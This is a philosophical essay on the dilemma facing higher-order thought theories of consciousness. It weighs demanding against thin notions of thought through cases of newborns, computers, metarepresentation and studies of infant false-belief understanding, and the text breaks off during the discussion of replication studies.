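# The dilemma for higher-order thought theories of consciousness: demanding and thin notions of thought

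## Higher-order thought theory and the argument against it

Higher-order thought theory is an account of what makes a mental state conscious. According to the theory, a pain or a visual impression is conscious when its subject also has a thought about being in that state. Without that thought, the pain or impression can still occur and affect what the subject does, but it is unconscious. The philosopher David Rosenthal set out the theory in *Two Concepts of Consciousness* (1986) and still defends it.

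Critics argue that the theory faces a dilemma over what counts as a "thought". If having a thought about one's own mental state takes rich concepts, the theory demands too much, because newborn babies and many animals seem to have experiences without having any such thoughts. If it takes only some capacity to detect one's own states, the theory demands too little. A computer can then have such thoughts, and so can a person whose brain registers something the person never notices, but neither seems to experience the detected state.

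### Which kind of consciousness

The word "conscious" applies to both creatures and mental states. A creature is conscious when it is awake and responsive. State consciousness is a property of individual mental states, and someone wide awake can have mental states that lack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives the philosopher David Armstrong's example of a driver deep in conversation who suddenly "comes to" and realizes that the last stretch of road went by unnoticed. The driver must have seen the road, or the car would have crashed, yet the seeing was apparently not conscious. Higher-order thought theory is an attempt to explain what that seeing lacked.

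Even when applied to states, "conscious" can mean two things. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, a phrase from a 1974 article by Thomas Nagel. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as the hurting of a pain or the look of red. A state is access-conscious, roughly, if its content is available for reasoning and for guiding action or speech. The two mostly occur together in ordinary human life, but philosophers disagree about whether either can occur alone and whether some kind of availability could explain experience. From here on, "conscious" means phenomenally conscious unless otherwise specified.

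Switching between these senses can make the argument against the theory seem to succeed or fail. A newborn is plainly awake, but that does not settle whether its pain is a conscious state. Rosenthal relies on this distinction when he says that animals that cannot think at all can be awake and respond to what they sense without any of their mental states being conscious. Similarly, data in a computer's memory are available to control what the machine does next, but that does not settle whether there is anything it is like to be the machine.

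### The transitivity principle

Higher-order theories start from an observation about ordinary usage. If someone reports being in pain while being wholly unaware of being in pain, nobody would call that pain conscious, as Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) point out in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*. This observation generalizes to the transitivity principle that a conscious state is one whose subject is in some way aware of being in it. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, treats the principle as a way of picking out what a theory of consciousness has to explain, rather than as part of any theory.

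The principle is not circular, even though "aware" sounds like another word for "conscious", because being conscious *of* something differs from a state's *being* conscious. To be conscious of a thing is to represent it mentally, and people can do that unconsciously. For example, a word that flashes by too quickly to see can still influence their next response. So the higher-order theorist explains conscious states by awareness, and awareness by representations that need not be conscious themselves.

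The awareness that makes a state conscious must seem direct to the person who has it. If a trusted friend tells me that I am jealous, I may come to believe it and so become aware of my jealousy, while the jealousy stays unconscious. The awareness must also be of oneself as being in the state, since noticing another person's anger does not make that anger conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal include both requirements in the principle by saying that one must be "appropriately" aware of oneself as being in the state, and they leave the account of what counts as appropriate to the theory.

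The example of the unnoticed pain supports only the claim that a mental state is not conscious unless the subject is aware of it. It gives no reason to think that awareness is enough to make a state conscious. To defend that further claim, a theorist has to specify what kind of awareness is enough.

Not everyone accepts the principle. Weisberg (2020), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, discusses Fred Dretske's example of someone who looks at an array of thirteen spots, then at the same array with one spot removed, and notices no difference. Dretske concluded that the viewer had a conscious experience of the extra spot without being conscious of having it. Weisberg replies that someone can be aware of an experience without being aware of how it differs from the next one. I doubt that the case settles much.

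The dilemma does not depend on it, because a critic can grant that a newborn is in some way aware of its pain and still deny that this awareness is a thought.

### Rosenthal's theory

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* presents William Lycan's argument that awareness of a mental state requires a higher-order state. A conscious state is one whose subject is aware of it. To be aware of something is to be in a mental state directed at it, and a mental state is directed at something only by representing it. So a conscious state is one that another of the subject's mental states represents. Lycan later gave up the step from awareness to representation because he came to think that attention could make people aware of their states without representing them.

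Theorists who keep that step must still say what kind of state does the representing. Armstrong took it to be a kind of inner perception. Rosenthal takes it to be a thought, partly because we have no sense organ for perceiving our own minds and the supposed inner perceptions have no sensory qualities of their own. In Weisberg's example, seeing a red ball is conscious when the person has, at about the same time, a thought with the content "I, myself, am seeing a red ball". The thought has to assert this, because merely wondering whether one sees a ball does not make one aware of seeing it. The thought must also not rest on any inference or observation that the person is aware of making, which rules out cases like the friend's remark about jealousy.

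Rosenthal also requires an actual thought, whereas Peter Carruthers, another higher-order theorist, requires only that the state be available to a system that could produce one. Carruthers worries that actual thoughts about every detail of experience would overload the mind. Rosenthal objects that consciousness seems to be something going on now, and that it is unclear what an unused disposition could explain. Another difficulty for Carruthers's view is that people are disposed to become aware of many things that were not conscious a moment ago, such as the feeling in the left foot.

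The higher-order thought is usually unconscious, and the theory depends on this. If every mental state were conscious, the thought that makes a pain conscious would need a third-order thought about it, which would need a fourth-order thought, and so on without end. Rosenthal avoids this regress by holding that the thought about the pain can make the pain conscious without being conscious itself.

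Higher-order thought theory requires unconscious mental states, so Rosenthal defines a mental state without mentioning consciousness, as a state that is about something or has a sensory quality. For example, someone with a headache may forget it during an interesting conversation and then notice it again. We do not usually conclude that they had two short headaches. On Rosenthal's view, they had one headache that was unconscious for part of the time.

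On this theory, the headache is unconscious if the sufferer has no higher-order thought about it, and conscious in the ordinary way if the sufferer has an unconscious one. If a further thought makes that higher-order thought conscious too, the sufferer is introspecting, that is, deliberately attending to the headache.

Rosenthal suggests that because these thoughts are unconscious, the complaint that the theory is too intellectual largely fails. This answers part of the complaint, since it explains why nobody notices a stream of judgments accompanying each sensation. But an unconscious thought needs its concepts just as much as a conscious one does, and because introspection rarely reveals these thoughts, nobody can use it to settle how rich they are.

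### The dilemma in premises

The theory comes to a biconditional:

> A mental state is conscious if and only if its subject has a suitable higher-order thought about being in it.

Berger and Mylopoulos (2024), in *HOTT and heavy*, state it in much the same way, but use "just in case" instead of "if and only if". The "only if" makes the thought necessary for a state to be conscious, and the "if" makes it sufficient.

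A higher-order thought might be false, so that someone seems to be seeing red while in no visual state at all. Weisberg and Rosenthal accept that, for that person, this would be just like seeing red. Some defenders, including Berger and Brown (2021) in *Conceptualizing Consciousness*, therefore prefer to talk about what experience a subject has instead of about a property of an existing state. With a change of wording, the dilemma can apply to their view too, because it concerns what it takes to have the thought, whether or not the thought is true.

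A "suitable" thought meets the conditions above: it is actual, assertive, apparently unmediated and about oneself. These conditions do not specify how much a creature must be able to do to have a thought. On the demanding notion, a higher-order thought needs concepts of mental states as such, and perhaps a concept of oneself or a language. Weisberg, who defends the theory, requires the thought to pick out mental states as such, as states of seeing or hearing. On the thin notion, a higher-order thought needs only a capacity to detect or discriminate one's own states. Defenders have moved some way towards this notion too. According to Brown, Lau and LeDoux (2019), in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, higher-order theorists typically have a "lean" conception of thought in mind, and in some versions of the approach a monitoring mechanism in the brain serves as the higher-order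 thought.

Three cases can test these notions. The first is a newborn in pain, for example from a heel prick. The second is a computer reading its own memory registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on. The third is a person whose brain detects an error that the person never notices. For example, a typist hits the wrong key and carries on typing, unaware that some process in their brain has detected the mismatch between the intended and actual movements.

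The necessity half of the dilemma uses the newborn.

1. To have a higher-order thought about a mental state, a subject needs a concept of that kind of mental state as such. (The demanding notion)
2. A newborn has no such concepts.
3. So a newborn has no higher-order thoughts. (From 1 and 2)
4. A newborn's pain is conscious.
5. So some conscious states occur without a higher-order thought, and the "only if" is false. (From 3 and 4)

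The sufficiency half uses the other two cases.

1. A subject that detects one of its own states thereby has a higher-order thought about that state. (The thin notion)
2. The computer detects the contents of its registers, and the typist, by way of a process in the brain, detects the mismatch.
3. So the computer and the typist have higher-order thoughts about those states. (From 1 and 2)
4. Neither state is conscious.
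5. So some higher-order thoughts occur without a conscious state, and the "if" is false. (From 3 and 4)

A defender could reject premise 4 of the necessity half and say that newborns feel nothing. This is coherent, but few people will find it easier to believe than that a philosophical theory is false. The computer is a weaker case than it first appears, because the biconditional is about mental states and a defender can deny that the contents of a register are mental. The typist's case is meant to meet this reply, since an intention to press a key is a mental state and the typist undoubtedly has a mind. A defender can still question premise 2 in that case, on the ground that a process in the typist's brain detected something and the typist did not. But this objection already requires more for something to count as a thought than the thin notion does.

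Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, count self-monitoring as one of two meanings of "consciousness", but they mean monitoring that leads to a subjective sense of certainty or error. The typist has no such sense, so the monitoring in the typist's brain does not count as consciousness on their account. Rosenthal, the chief defender of higher-order thought theory, also agrees that people can monitor their own cognitive states unconsciously. Because the solution to an abandoned problem can suddenly come to mind, he infers that something was checking the unconscious steps for relevance. So he cannot easily adopt the thin notion either.

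### Where the two halves come from

Critics have often raised the two halves of the dilemma as separate objections. Nagel held that experience occurs in animals without language or thought, and Rosenthal called the problem of infants and animals "perhaps the strongest objection" to the theory, answering that thoughts about one's own sensations can be very simple. More than thirty years later, Brown and colleagues still listed as a common complaint that the theory requires too much sophistication. *Simple minds* contains a version of the argument for fish, lizards and insects, along with a parallel dilemma for theories that explain consciousness by thoughts about the world. Carruthers largely accepts the consequence for animals, arguing in *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much* that few nonhuman animals are likely to have experiences, and that this matters less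 to the study of their minds than people suppose.

Georges Rey raised a version of the objection from detection in 1983, when he pointed out that ordinary computers can scan their own internal states, though nobody thinks they are conscious. His target was broader than higher-order thoughts, and he concluded that the concept of consciousness was itself incoherent. Psychologists have since claimed that people can judge their own performance on stimuli they do not consciously see, which would be a human version of Rey's example.

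Berger and Mylopoulos use the terms "necessity" horn and "sufficiency" horn, but in reply to Jonathan Birch's related dilemma about applying theories of consciousness to animals. The two objections are worth putting together because the obvious way to fix one makes the other worse. Loosening the standard so that newborns meet it may allow computers to meet it too.

### The missing premise

"May" is the important word. Here is how the three cases come out, taking the critic's judgments about experience for granted.

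| Case | Thought, on the demanding notion? | Thought, on the thin notion? | Experience of the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn in pain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computer reading its registers | No | Yes | No |
| Error the typist never notices | No | Yes | No |

Neither notion matches the last column. But a notion stricter than the thin one and looser than the demanding one might match it exactly, by including the newborn and excluding the other two. So the failure of these two notions does not show that every notion of thought fails.

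Let *D* be the set of cases that meet the demanding standard for thought, *T* the set that meet the thin standard, and *E* the set with experience. Whatever meets the demanding standard also meets the thin one, so *D* lies inside *T*. The necessity half of the dilemma shows that some members of *E* are outside *D*, and the sufficiency half shows that some members of *T* are outside *E*. Both can be true while *E* contains *D* and lies inside *T*. An intermediate notion of thought that picks out exactly *E* would then make the biconditional true, so the theory can survive even if both halves of the dilemma are sound.

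To refute the theory, then, the critic also needs the premise that no intermediate notion of thought that fits the cases is principled. The word "principled" is needed because it is easy to fit the cases by defining a thought as whatever newborns have and computers lack, but a theory with that definition explains nothing. A notion is principled only if there is a reason, other than the wish to get these cases right, to draw the line where it does.

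An older dispute shows the difference. Critics asked why, if being aware of a state makes it conscious, being aware of a state of one's liver does not make that state conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal offer two replies. The first is that liver states may be unable to trigger the right sort of awareness, because people are not built that way. On its own, this comes close to restating the fact it is meant to explain. The second is that nobody becomes aware of a liver state in a way that seems unmediated. This reply is better because the theory already needed the same condition to deal with jealousy.

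A critic could support the further premise most decisively by finding a system that has no experience but meets every standard of self-detection that a newborn meets. Any notion of thought loose enough to include the newborn would then include the system too, so no intermediate notion would fit, principled or not. A critic could also doubt more generally that there is a real boundary for a definition of thought to follow. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering raises this doubt about the line between perception and thought, arguing that a computer contains only data structures and algorithms, and that it is hard to say which of them would be the thoughts. A defender has to show that some boundary of the right kind exists and that newborns fall on the right side of it.

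## From detecting a state to having a thought about it

Notions of thought range from thin to demanding. At least six different things could count as a "thought about one's own state", and each requires more than the one before.

| Grade | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mere covariation | A person's heart rate rises with their anxiety | |
| Monitoring signal | A circuit checks whether data in a computer's memory have become corrupted | The signal has the function of carrying this information |
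| Nonconceptual metarepresentation | A burst of dopamine in the brain indicates that an expectation of reward was too low | The signal concerns what another representation represents |
| Thought with a simple concept | A toddler recognizes an ache as the same kind she had yesterday | The toddler has a concept of the ache, which she can use in other thoughts |
| Thought with a concept of experience or belief as such | A child realizes that she only *thought* there were sweets in the box | The child understands the state as a mental one, which may not match the world |
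| Conscious introspection | An adult attends to a headache and notices that it throbs | The thought is itself conscious |

A metarepresentation represents another representation as a representation, rather than merely varying with it. It is nonconceptual if having it requires no concepts. On the thin notion, a monitoring signal counts as a thought, and perhaps mere covariation does too. The demanding notion requires a concept of experience or belief as such. An intermediate notion must therefore require nonconceptual metarepresentation or simple concepts, or add some other kind of condition.

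The theory does not require conscious introspection, since Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious. But in *HOTT and heavy*, Berger and Mylopoulos take these thoughts to be conceptual, so nonconceptual metarepresentation would not be enough on their version of the theory.

### Why covariation is nearly trivial

Scientists often use the word "representation" loosely. In the loosest sense described in *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), any non-constant function of some data represents those data. Heart rate then represents anxiety, and green leaves represent past sunlight. This sense is harmless if a researcher only wants to know what information a system contains, but it is much too loose for an account of higher-order thought.

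A neural network that classifies photographs turns the input *x* into a first layer of activity, *h*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), then turns that into a second layer, *h*₂ = *f*₂(*h*₁), and so on. If any function of a thing represents it, then *h*₁ represents the photograph, *h*₂ represents *h*₁, and every layer from *h*₂ onward is a representation of a representation. If a higher-order representation is also sufficient for consciousness, an ordinary photo classifier has conscious states. Kanai and Fujisawa (2024) raise this problem in *Toward a universal theory of consciousness*, where they write the supposed metarepresentation as *y* = *f*(*x*). They warn that it leads to a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is nearly everywhere.

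Calling *h*₂ higher-order also explains nothing about the network. Since *h*₂ = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*)), it is also a function of the photograph, and we can describe everything it does by treating it as another representation of the photograph. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the same point in *Can LLMs Introspect?* about transformers, the networks behind current language models. Every layer of a transformer takes the model's internal states as input, but a model that uses those states to classify a film review as positive or negative is not introspecting.

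Covariation alone also cannot account for error. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The wearer's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so the information they carry doesn't explain why they are wrong. Higher-order thought theory needs more than covariation, because it allows a person to have a false thought about which state they are in.

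One might hope to fix the problem by requiring the *best* correlation instead of any correlation. The psychologist Marius Usher proposed a theory of this kind. Roughly, an internal state *R* represents *S* if two conditions hold for every rival cause *S*′ and every rival internal state *R*′:

- *P*(*R* | *S*) > *P*(*R* | *S*′), so *S* makes *R* more likely than any other cause does
- *P*(*S* | *R*) > *P*(*S* | *R*′), so *R* makes *S* more likely than any other internal state does

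Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, argue that no informational theory can distinguish a metarepresentation from a state that is about the world but is regularly caused by another representation. *Information and Metacognition*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a red ball rolling towards someone. Separate areas of the brain register the ball's color and its motion, and a later state combines the two. Intuitively, the later state represents a moving red object. But the ball produces that state only through the earlier ones, so they should predict it at least as well as the ball does. The first condition then gives no reason to say that the later state represents the ball rather than the earlier states.

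Sebastián and Artiga make this argument about the motion state alone, which is not quite right, because a rolling blue ball would produce a motion state without producing the later one. But the argument works for the color and motion states together. Something other than correlations must therefore determine what the later state is about.

### Representing a process instead of a state

Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025), in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, try to avoid the problem by proposing that a metarepresentation represents the process *f* that turns an input into a first-order representation, rather than the output of that process. Their proposal develops earlier work by the psychologist Axel Cleeremans, whose models included a second network that received both the input and the output of a first network.

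To show that a network can represent processes, they trained 600 small networks on each of 41 collections of images or sounds. Each network had 4,096 connection weights, which determine how it transforms its input. A "meta-network" then learned to compress a network's weights into 16 numbers. A simple classifier given these numbers correctly identified whether a network had learned from images or sounds in all 4,100 test cases. When given the raw weights instead, it classified every network as visual and so scored 50%.

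Identifying the particular collection was harder. The classifier was right 25.4% of the time, and the paper gives the chance level as 10%. The test used twenty collections, so 10% is presumably the accuracy of guessing among the ten of the right kind.

The proposal does block the argument about layers. The second layer of a photo classifier receives the first layer's activity but not its weights, so it does not represent the first layer's process merely by coming after it.

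But the loose notion of representation causes the same trouble again. The first layer's activity is a function of its weights as well as of the photograph, so if any function of a thing represents it, the first layer already represents its own process. Ruling this out requires a stricter account of representation, and with such an account, it is less clear that the switch from states to processes was necessary.

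This also may not be the kind of representation that higher-order thought theory needs. A thought that I am seeing red is about a state I am in now. The 16 numbers describe how a network processes images in general, and they stay the same whether it is processing a picture of an aeroplane or nothing. Kanai and colleagues left out current activity to isolate the contribution of the process, and they say that later models should include both. They also acknowledge that one brain area cannot read the connection strengths in another, and suggest that it might learn about the process from matched inputs and outputs. So the experiment shows that weights contain information about what a network does, but it does not yet supply a higher-order thought.

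### Signals with a function

A monitoring signal differs from mere covariation because it has a function. Egan describes a later account by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, on which an output can acquire a function by contributing to a system's evolutionary success, through learning, or by helping an organism persist. A designer can also give an output a function.

For example, some computer memory stores an extra "parity" bit with each block of data, chosen so that the total number of ones is even. If a fault flips one bit, the total becomes odd and a circuit reports an error. If two bits flip, the total is even again and the circuit reports no error, even though the block is corrupted. This is a mistake because engineers designed the circuit to detect corruption. A calm heartbeat in an anxious person is not a mistake of this kind, because the heart's function is not to report anxiety.

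The parity circuit monitors the computer's own representations, but it works the same way whether a block encodes a bank balance or part of a photograph. Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, requires more of a metarepresentation, namely that its correctness depend on the *content* of another representation. For example, a remark that the price on a shop's tag is lower than last week's is about the tag's content, while a remark that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is only about its form.

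Shea argues that some signals in the brain meet this standard without any concepts. In experiments by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys learned that a light or sound preceded a squirt of juice by about a second. When the juice came without the cue, certain dopamine neurons fired in a burst. When the cue came first, they fired at the cue and did not respond to the juice. When the cue came but the juice did not, their firing dropped at the moment the juice was due. So the neurons seemed to signal the difference between the reward the monkey received and the reward it expected.

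In the standard model, this difference is δ = *r* − *V*, where *r* is the actual reward and *V* the expected one. The system then changes its expectation to *V* + αδ, where α sets the speed of learning. Suppose a monkey expects 5 units of juice and gets 8. The error is 3, and with α = 0.1 the new expectation is 5.3. According to Shea, the signal represents the expectation as too low by a certain amount and also carries an instruction to raise it. Whether the signal is correct depends on what the expectation represented, as his standard requires.

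One could instead interpret the signal as meaning only that there was more juice than usual, which is a fact about the world. *Predictive processing and the representation wars* goes further, arguing that prediction and error signals concern only immediate conditions, and that one can explain how they work without calling them representations. Shea's interpretation seems better for the dopamine signal, since it serves to correct an expectation and the right correction depends on how far off that expectation was.

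However, this does little to help a defender of higher-order thought theory. If Shea is right, a one-line learning rule has a nonconceptual metarepresentation. The typist's unnoticed error signal may well be one too, because it compares an actual movement with the content of an intention. So a defender who counts all nonconceptual metarepresentations as thoughts has not ruled out that this signal is a thought.

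### A device that declines when unsure

It can be hard to tell whether a system represents its own state or only the world. For example, a simple device has to guess which of two equally likely sources sent it a signal. Signals from the positive source have a mean of +0.5, and those from the negative source have a mean of −0.5. Noise with a variance of 1 affects both, so the device receives a reading *x* that could have come from either.

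If the noise has the usual bell-shaped distribution, a reading of *x* is *e*ˣ times as likely to come from the positive source as from the negative one. Since the sources are equally likely to begin with,

> *P*(positive | *x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

The device's confidence is 0.62 when *x* = 0.5 and 0.88 when *x* = 2. For a negative reading, it guesses "negative" with the same confidence as for a positive reading of the same size.

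Suppose the device declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 70%. It then declines about 55% of the time and gets about 80% of its answers right, compared with about 69% if it always answered. A device could follow this rule without calculating a probability, even though the behavior looks like metacognition, the monitoring or control of one's own cognitive processes. Confidence reaches 70% exactly when the size of the reading reaches ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the rule is equivalent to "decline when |*x*| is under 0.85".

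The device responds to its own state, since *x* is a reading inside it, and on the thin notion that is enough for it to represent that state. But the reading is about the source. The figure of 0.88 could mean that the device's judgment has an 88% chance of being right, or just that the source has an 88% chance of being positive. Nothing in the device requires the first interpretation, so there is no reason to attribute more than a representation of the world to it. The formula is the two-option case of softmax, which neural networks commonly use to turn scores into probabilities. Kanai and colleagues doubt for a similar reason that softmax confidence is a metarepresentation. Animals that decline difficult tests also raise the question of whether they represent their own states or only the world.

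One way to investigate is to separate what a signal supposedly represents from the cue that triggers it, as Singh and colleagues recommend. Suppose the variance of the noise rises from 1 to 4. The correct formula is now 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ⸍⁴), so the confidence for a reading of 2 should be only 0.62. The device still calculates 0.88 and answers, because it was tracking the size of the reading rather than the reading's reliability.

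A better device could keep an estimate *v* of the variance of its own noise and decline when |*x*| is under 0.85*v*. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) proposes that brains do something like this. They combine a momentary estimate of the noise in a first-order representation with learned expectations about how noisy such representations usually are. Winter and Peters found earlier that mistaken expectations about central and peripheral vision could explain why people's confidence sometimes fails to match their accuracy.

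It is still not obvious that *v* is about the device. If the noise comes from fog between the source and the sensor, *v* may be an estimate of the weather. If the noise comes from the sensor, *v* is more plausibly a metarepresentation, since it determines how far to trust what the reading indicates about the source. But the improved device is hardly more complicated than the original, and it seems no more likely to experience anything.

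Singh and colleagues ran a comparable test on language models. Earlier research had suggested that a model can detect when researchers add a concept directly to its internal activity. Their experiment also included trials that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept. With one version of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B correctly classified 40% of the interventions on its internal activity but attributed 38% of them to the prompt. Its answers seemed to reflect that something was unusual but did not reliably identify what it was.

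Even a perfect score would not show that a model represents its own states as such, because a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeds a threshold might also get every trial right. Singh and colleagues compare the missing self-representation to "reflection" in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in memory, whereas a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A computer that merely reads its registers is only using values. But reflection is a routine feature of languages such as Python, so a computer can have self-descriptions too.

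### What a concept adds

Many theorists would say that none of these systems has a thought, because a thought is made of concepts. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on concepts lists mental representations, abilities and abstract objects as the main options. Philosophers agree more about the signs that someone has a concept, and three of those signs matter here.

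A thinker can recombine concepts to form new thoughts. According to Gareth Evans's "generality constraint", someone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. A toddler with a concept of an ache can use it to think that the ache is back, that it is worse than yesterday's, or that it has gone. By contrast, the reward signal can indicate only that an expectation was too high or too low.

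Concepts also support inference. If the toddler recognizes the ache as the kind that comes from running, she can conclude that resting will help. People can also misapply concepts. Someone who expects hot water may briefly mistake the feeling of a cold splash for a burn.

Being able to sort things into categories is not enough for having thoughts about them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of English speakers, who can hear a sharp difference between /r/ and /l/ without having any representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thinking. Likewise, a creature's brain might sort its own states into kinds without the creature having a concept of any of them.

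Some philosophers require much less than this for having a concept, and others require more. The least demanding view requires only an ability to discriminate, and on that view "simple concepts" are no stricter a requirement than monitoring signals. The most demanding view requires language. Jerry Fodor rejected the idea that having a concept consists in being ready to make certain inferences. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, quotes his alternative, that to have a concept is to be able to think about the relevant things as such. This doesn't help define a higher-order thought, because it explains concepts in terms of thoughts. So a defender who says that higher-order thoughts are conceptual still has to specify which abilities those thoughts require.

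The requirement affects whether metacognition is evidence of higher-order thoughts. Joëlle Proust (2019) observes that some developmental psychologists resist attributing metacognition to young children because they understand it as "knowing what one knows", which seems to require a concept of knowledge. Proust thinks that creatures can monitor their confidence without concepts of mental states. Berger and Mylopoulos allow for this, so they do not treat metacognition in animals as clear evidence of higher-order thoughts.

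Having a simple concept of a state also differs from having a concept of it as a mental state. Research on understanding other minds offers a parallel. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly describe how an infant or animal could keep track of what others believe without a concept of belief. It could track "registration", a simpler relation that holds roughly when an individual has encountered an object in a certain place. Tracking registration is often enough to predict where the individual will look for the object, even after someone has moved it.

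In a symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's article, Cameron Buckner objects that it is unclear what would make something represent registration instead of the visible cues to it. Some theories of representation are so permissive that ordinary learning from reward would count as representing other minds. Buckner suggests requiring an open-ended ability to learn new cues to the same hidden state. A similar requirement might distinguish a simple concept of pain from a fixed reaction to pain.

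The toddler in the table does not need to know that aches are mental, that other people have them, or that something can seem to be so when it is not. A child with a concept of belief as such understands that she can believe there are sweets in a box that contains none. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children seem not to acquire an explicit concept of belief that they can put into words until between the ages of three and four. Belief may be harder to grasp than pain or seeing, so this does not establish when children acquire those concepts, but the age gap gives some reason to doubt that newborns have them.

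## If thought is demanding: infants, animals and experience without it

The necessity half of the dilemma took a newborn in pain as its example. With animals added, the argument goes like this.

1. Infants and many animals have conscious experiences.
2. They have no concepts of mental states as such.
3. So a creature can have conscious experiences without having concepts of mental states as such.

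The philosopher Dale Jamieson and the biologist Marc Bekoff pressed this objection against Carruthers in 1992. Abbate (2014), in *Nonhuman Animals*, notes that Fred Dretske also complained of the conceptual burden. Dretske and Michael Tye offered rival first-order theories, on which a perception is conscious if it has the right sort of nonconceptual content and is available to the systems that form beliefs and make decisions. A creature can have such perceptions without any thoughts about its own mind, and Tye thought that even insects might have them.

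The argument does not depend on a first-order theory being true. It needs only one creature, but both premises have to be true of that creature. Many people would say that a chimpanzee obviously has experiences, but researchers still argue about whether chimpanzees think about mental states. Bees very probably don't think about mental states, but it is much less obvious that they feel anything. The critic needs a creature for which both premises are fairly safe, and a human newborn is probably the best candidate. Someone who is 95% sure that the newborn feels the heel prick, and 95% sure that it lacks the concept, should be at least 90% sure of the conclusion, because the chance that at least one premise is false is at most 5% + 5%.

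The demanding notion also has an odd implication for older infants. If feeling pain requires a concept that children acquire at the age of two or three, then their pains don't hurt until then. Parents would presumably notice a change when the pains began to hurt, but toddlers cry over scraped knees both before and after they acquire the concept.

### What infants understand about beliefs

Most of the evidence for the second premise comes from research on how children understand other people. In the standard false-belief task, a child watches one doll hide a toy and leave. A second doll then moves the toy, and the experimenter asks where the first doll will look for it. Most three-year-olds pick the toy's actual location, while four-year-olds typically pick the place where the first doll left it and can explain why. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-analysis of theory-of-mind development*,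 pooled results from such tasks and concluded that children's understanding of belief really changes in the preschool years. The change still appeared when the task was simplified.

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, used a test without words. It relies on the fact that infants tend to look longer at unexpected events. An actor hid a toy slice of watermelon in a green box and then, on two more trials, reached into that box as if to get it. The toy then slid into a yellow box. For some infants, the actor watched the toy move, while for others the actor did not see it. Finally, the actor reached into one of the boxes and stayed still until the infant lost interest.

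When the actor had seen the toy move to the yellow box, infants looked longer if she reached into the green box. When she had not seen it move, they looked longer if she reached into the yellow box, where the toy actually was. In another condition, the actor watched the toy move to the yellow box but missed its return to the green one. Infants then looked longer if she reached into the green box, so they were not just expecting her to repeat her earlier reaches.

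Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that 15-month-olds understand, at least in a rudimentary way, that people act on beliefs and that these beliefs may be false. They considered a simpler explanation, that infants have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. They preferred their own explanation partly because they assume that children are born with a system for interpreting behavior in terms of goals, perceptions and beliefs. If that assumption is right, even newborns might have some concepts of mental states, and a higher-order thought theorist could keep the demanding notion and reject the second premise.

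However, the experiment was small, with 56 infants in eight groups, so only seven infants saw any given combination of events. Other laboratories also found it hard to reproduce. In *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018) counted 15 publications that used this kind of looking-time test for false beliefs, 11 of them from Baillargeon and her former students.

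*Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands* (Powell, Hobbs and colleagues, 2018) reports two larger versions of Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment, using a toy tomato and infants of 17 to 20 months. In the first, 43 infants looked for an average of 21.0 seconds when the experimenter reached where she had left the tomato, and 18.3 seconds when she reached where it really was. If they were tracking her false belief, they should have looked longer in the second case. The researchers then changed the procedure on Onishi and Baillargeon's advice, for example by having a visible person move the tomato so that it no longer seemed to move by itself. This time 79 infants looked for an average of 18.1 and 16.5 seconds, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

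These were not exact replications, since each infant saw both endings and the earlier trials differed. They also had no condition in which the experimenter knew where the tomato was, so it is hard to tell whether the infants had no expectation about a mistaken person or the procedure was bad at revealing expectations.

A second kind of test records where children look before a person acts. In 2007, Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that most of the 20 two-year-olds they tested correctly anticipated where someone with a false belief would reach. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 160 two-year-olds, with two of the original authors taking part. After exclusions, 22 of the remaining 49 children looked to the correct side, about as many as guessing would produce.

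But the children did little better on a practice trial in which the person had no false belief. Of the 90 children with usable data, only 49 looked to the correct side on that trial. So the test doesn't seem to reliably get two-year-olds to predict anything. Kampis and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about whether infants understand beliefs, and said only that people should stop citing the 2007 experiment as evidence that they do.

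Most other attempts have had similar results. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?* covers four influential tests of anticipatory looking, only one of which replicated reliably. Kaltefleiter (2022) tested 185 children at the ages of two, three and four, and did not reproduce an earlier positive finding. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four different tests. Two failed to replicate earlier findings, and the other two gave limited evidence that depended on the order of events. Children who did well on one test were no more likely to do well on another, which would be surprising if all four measured the same understanding.

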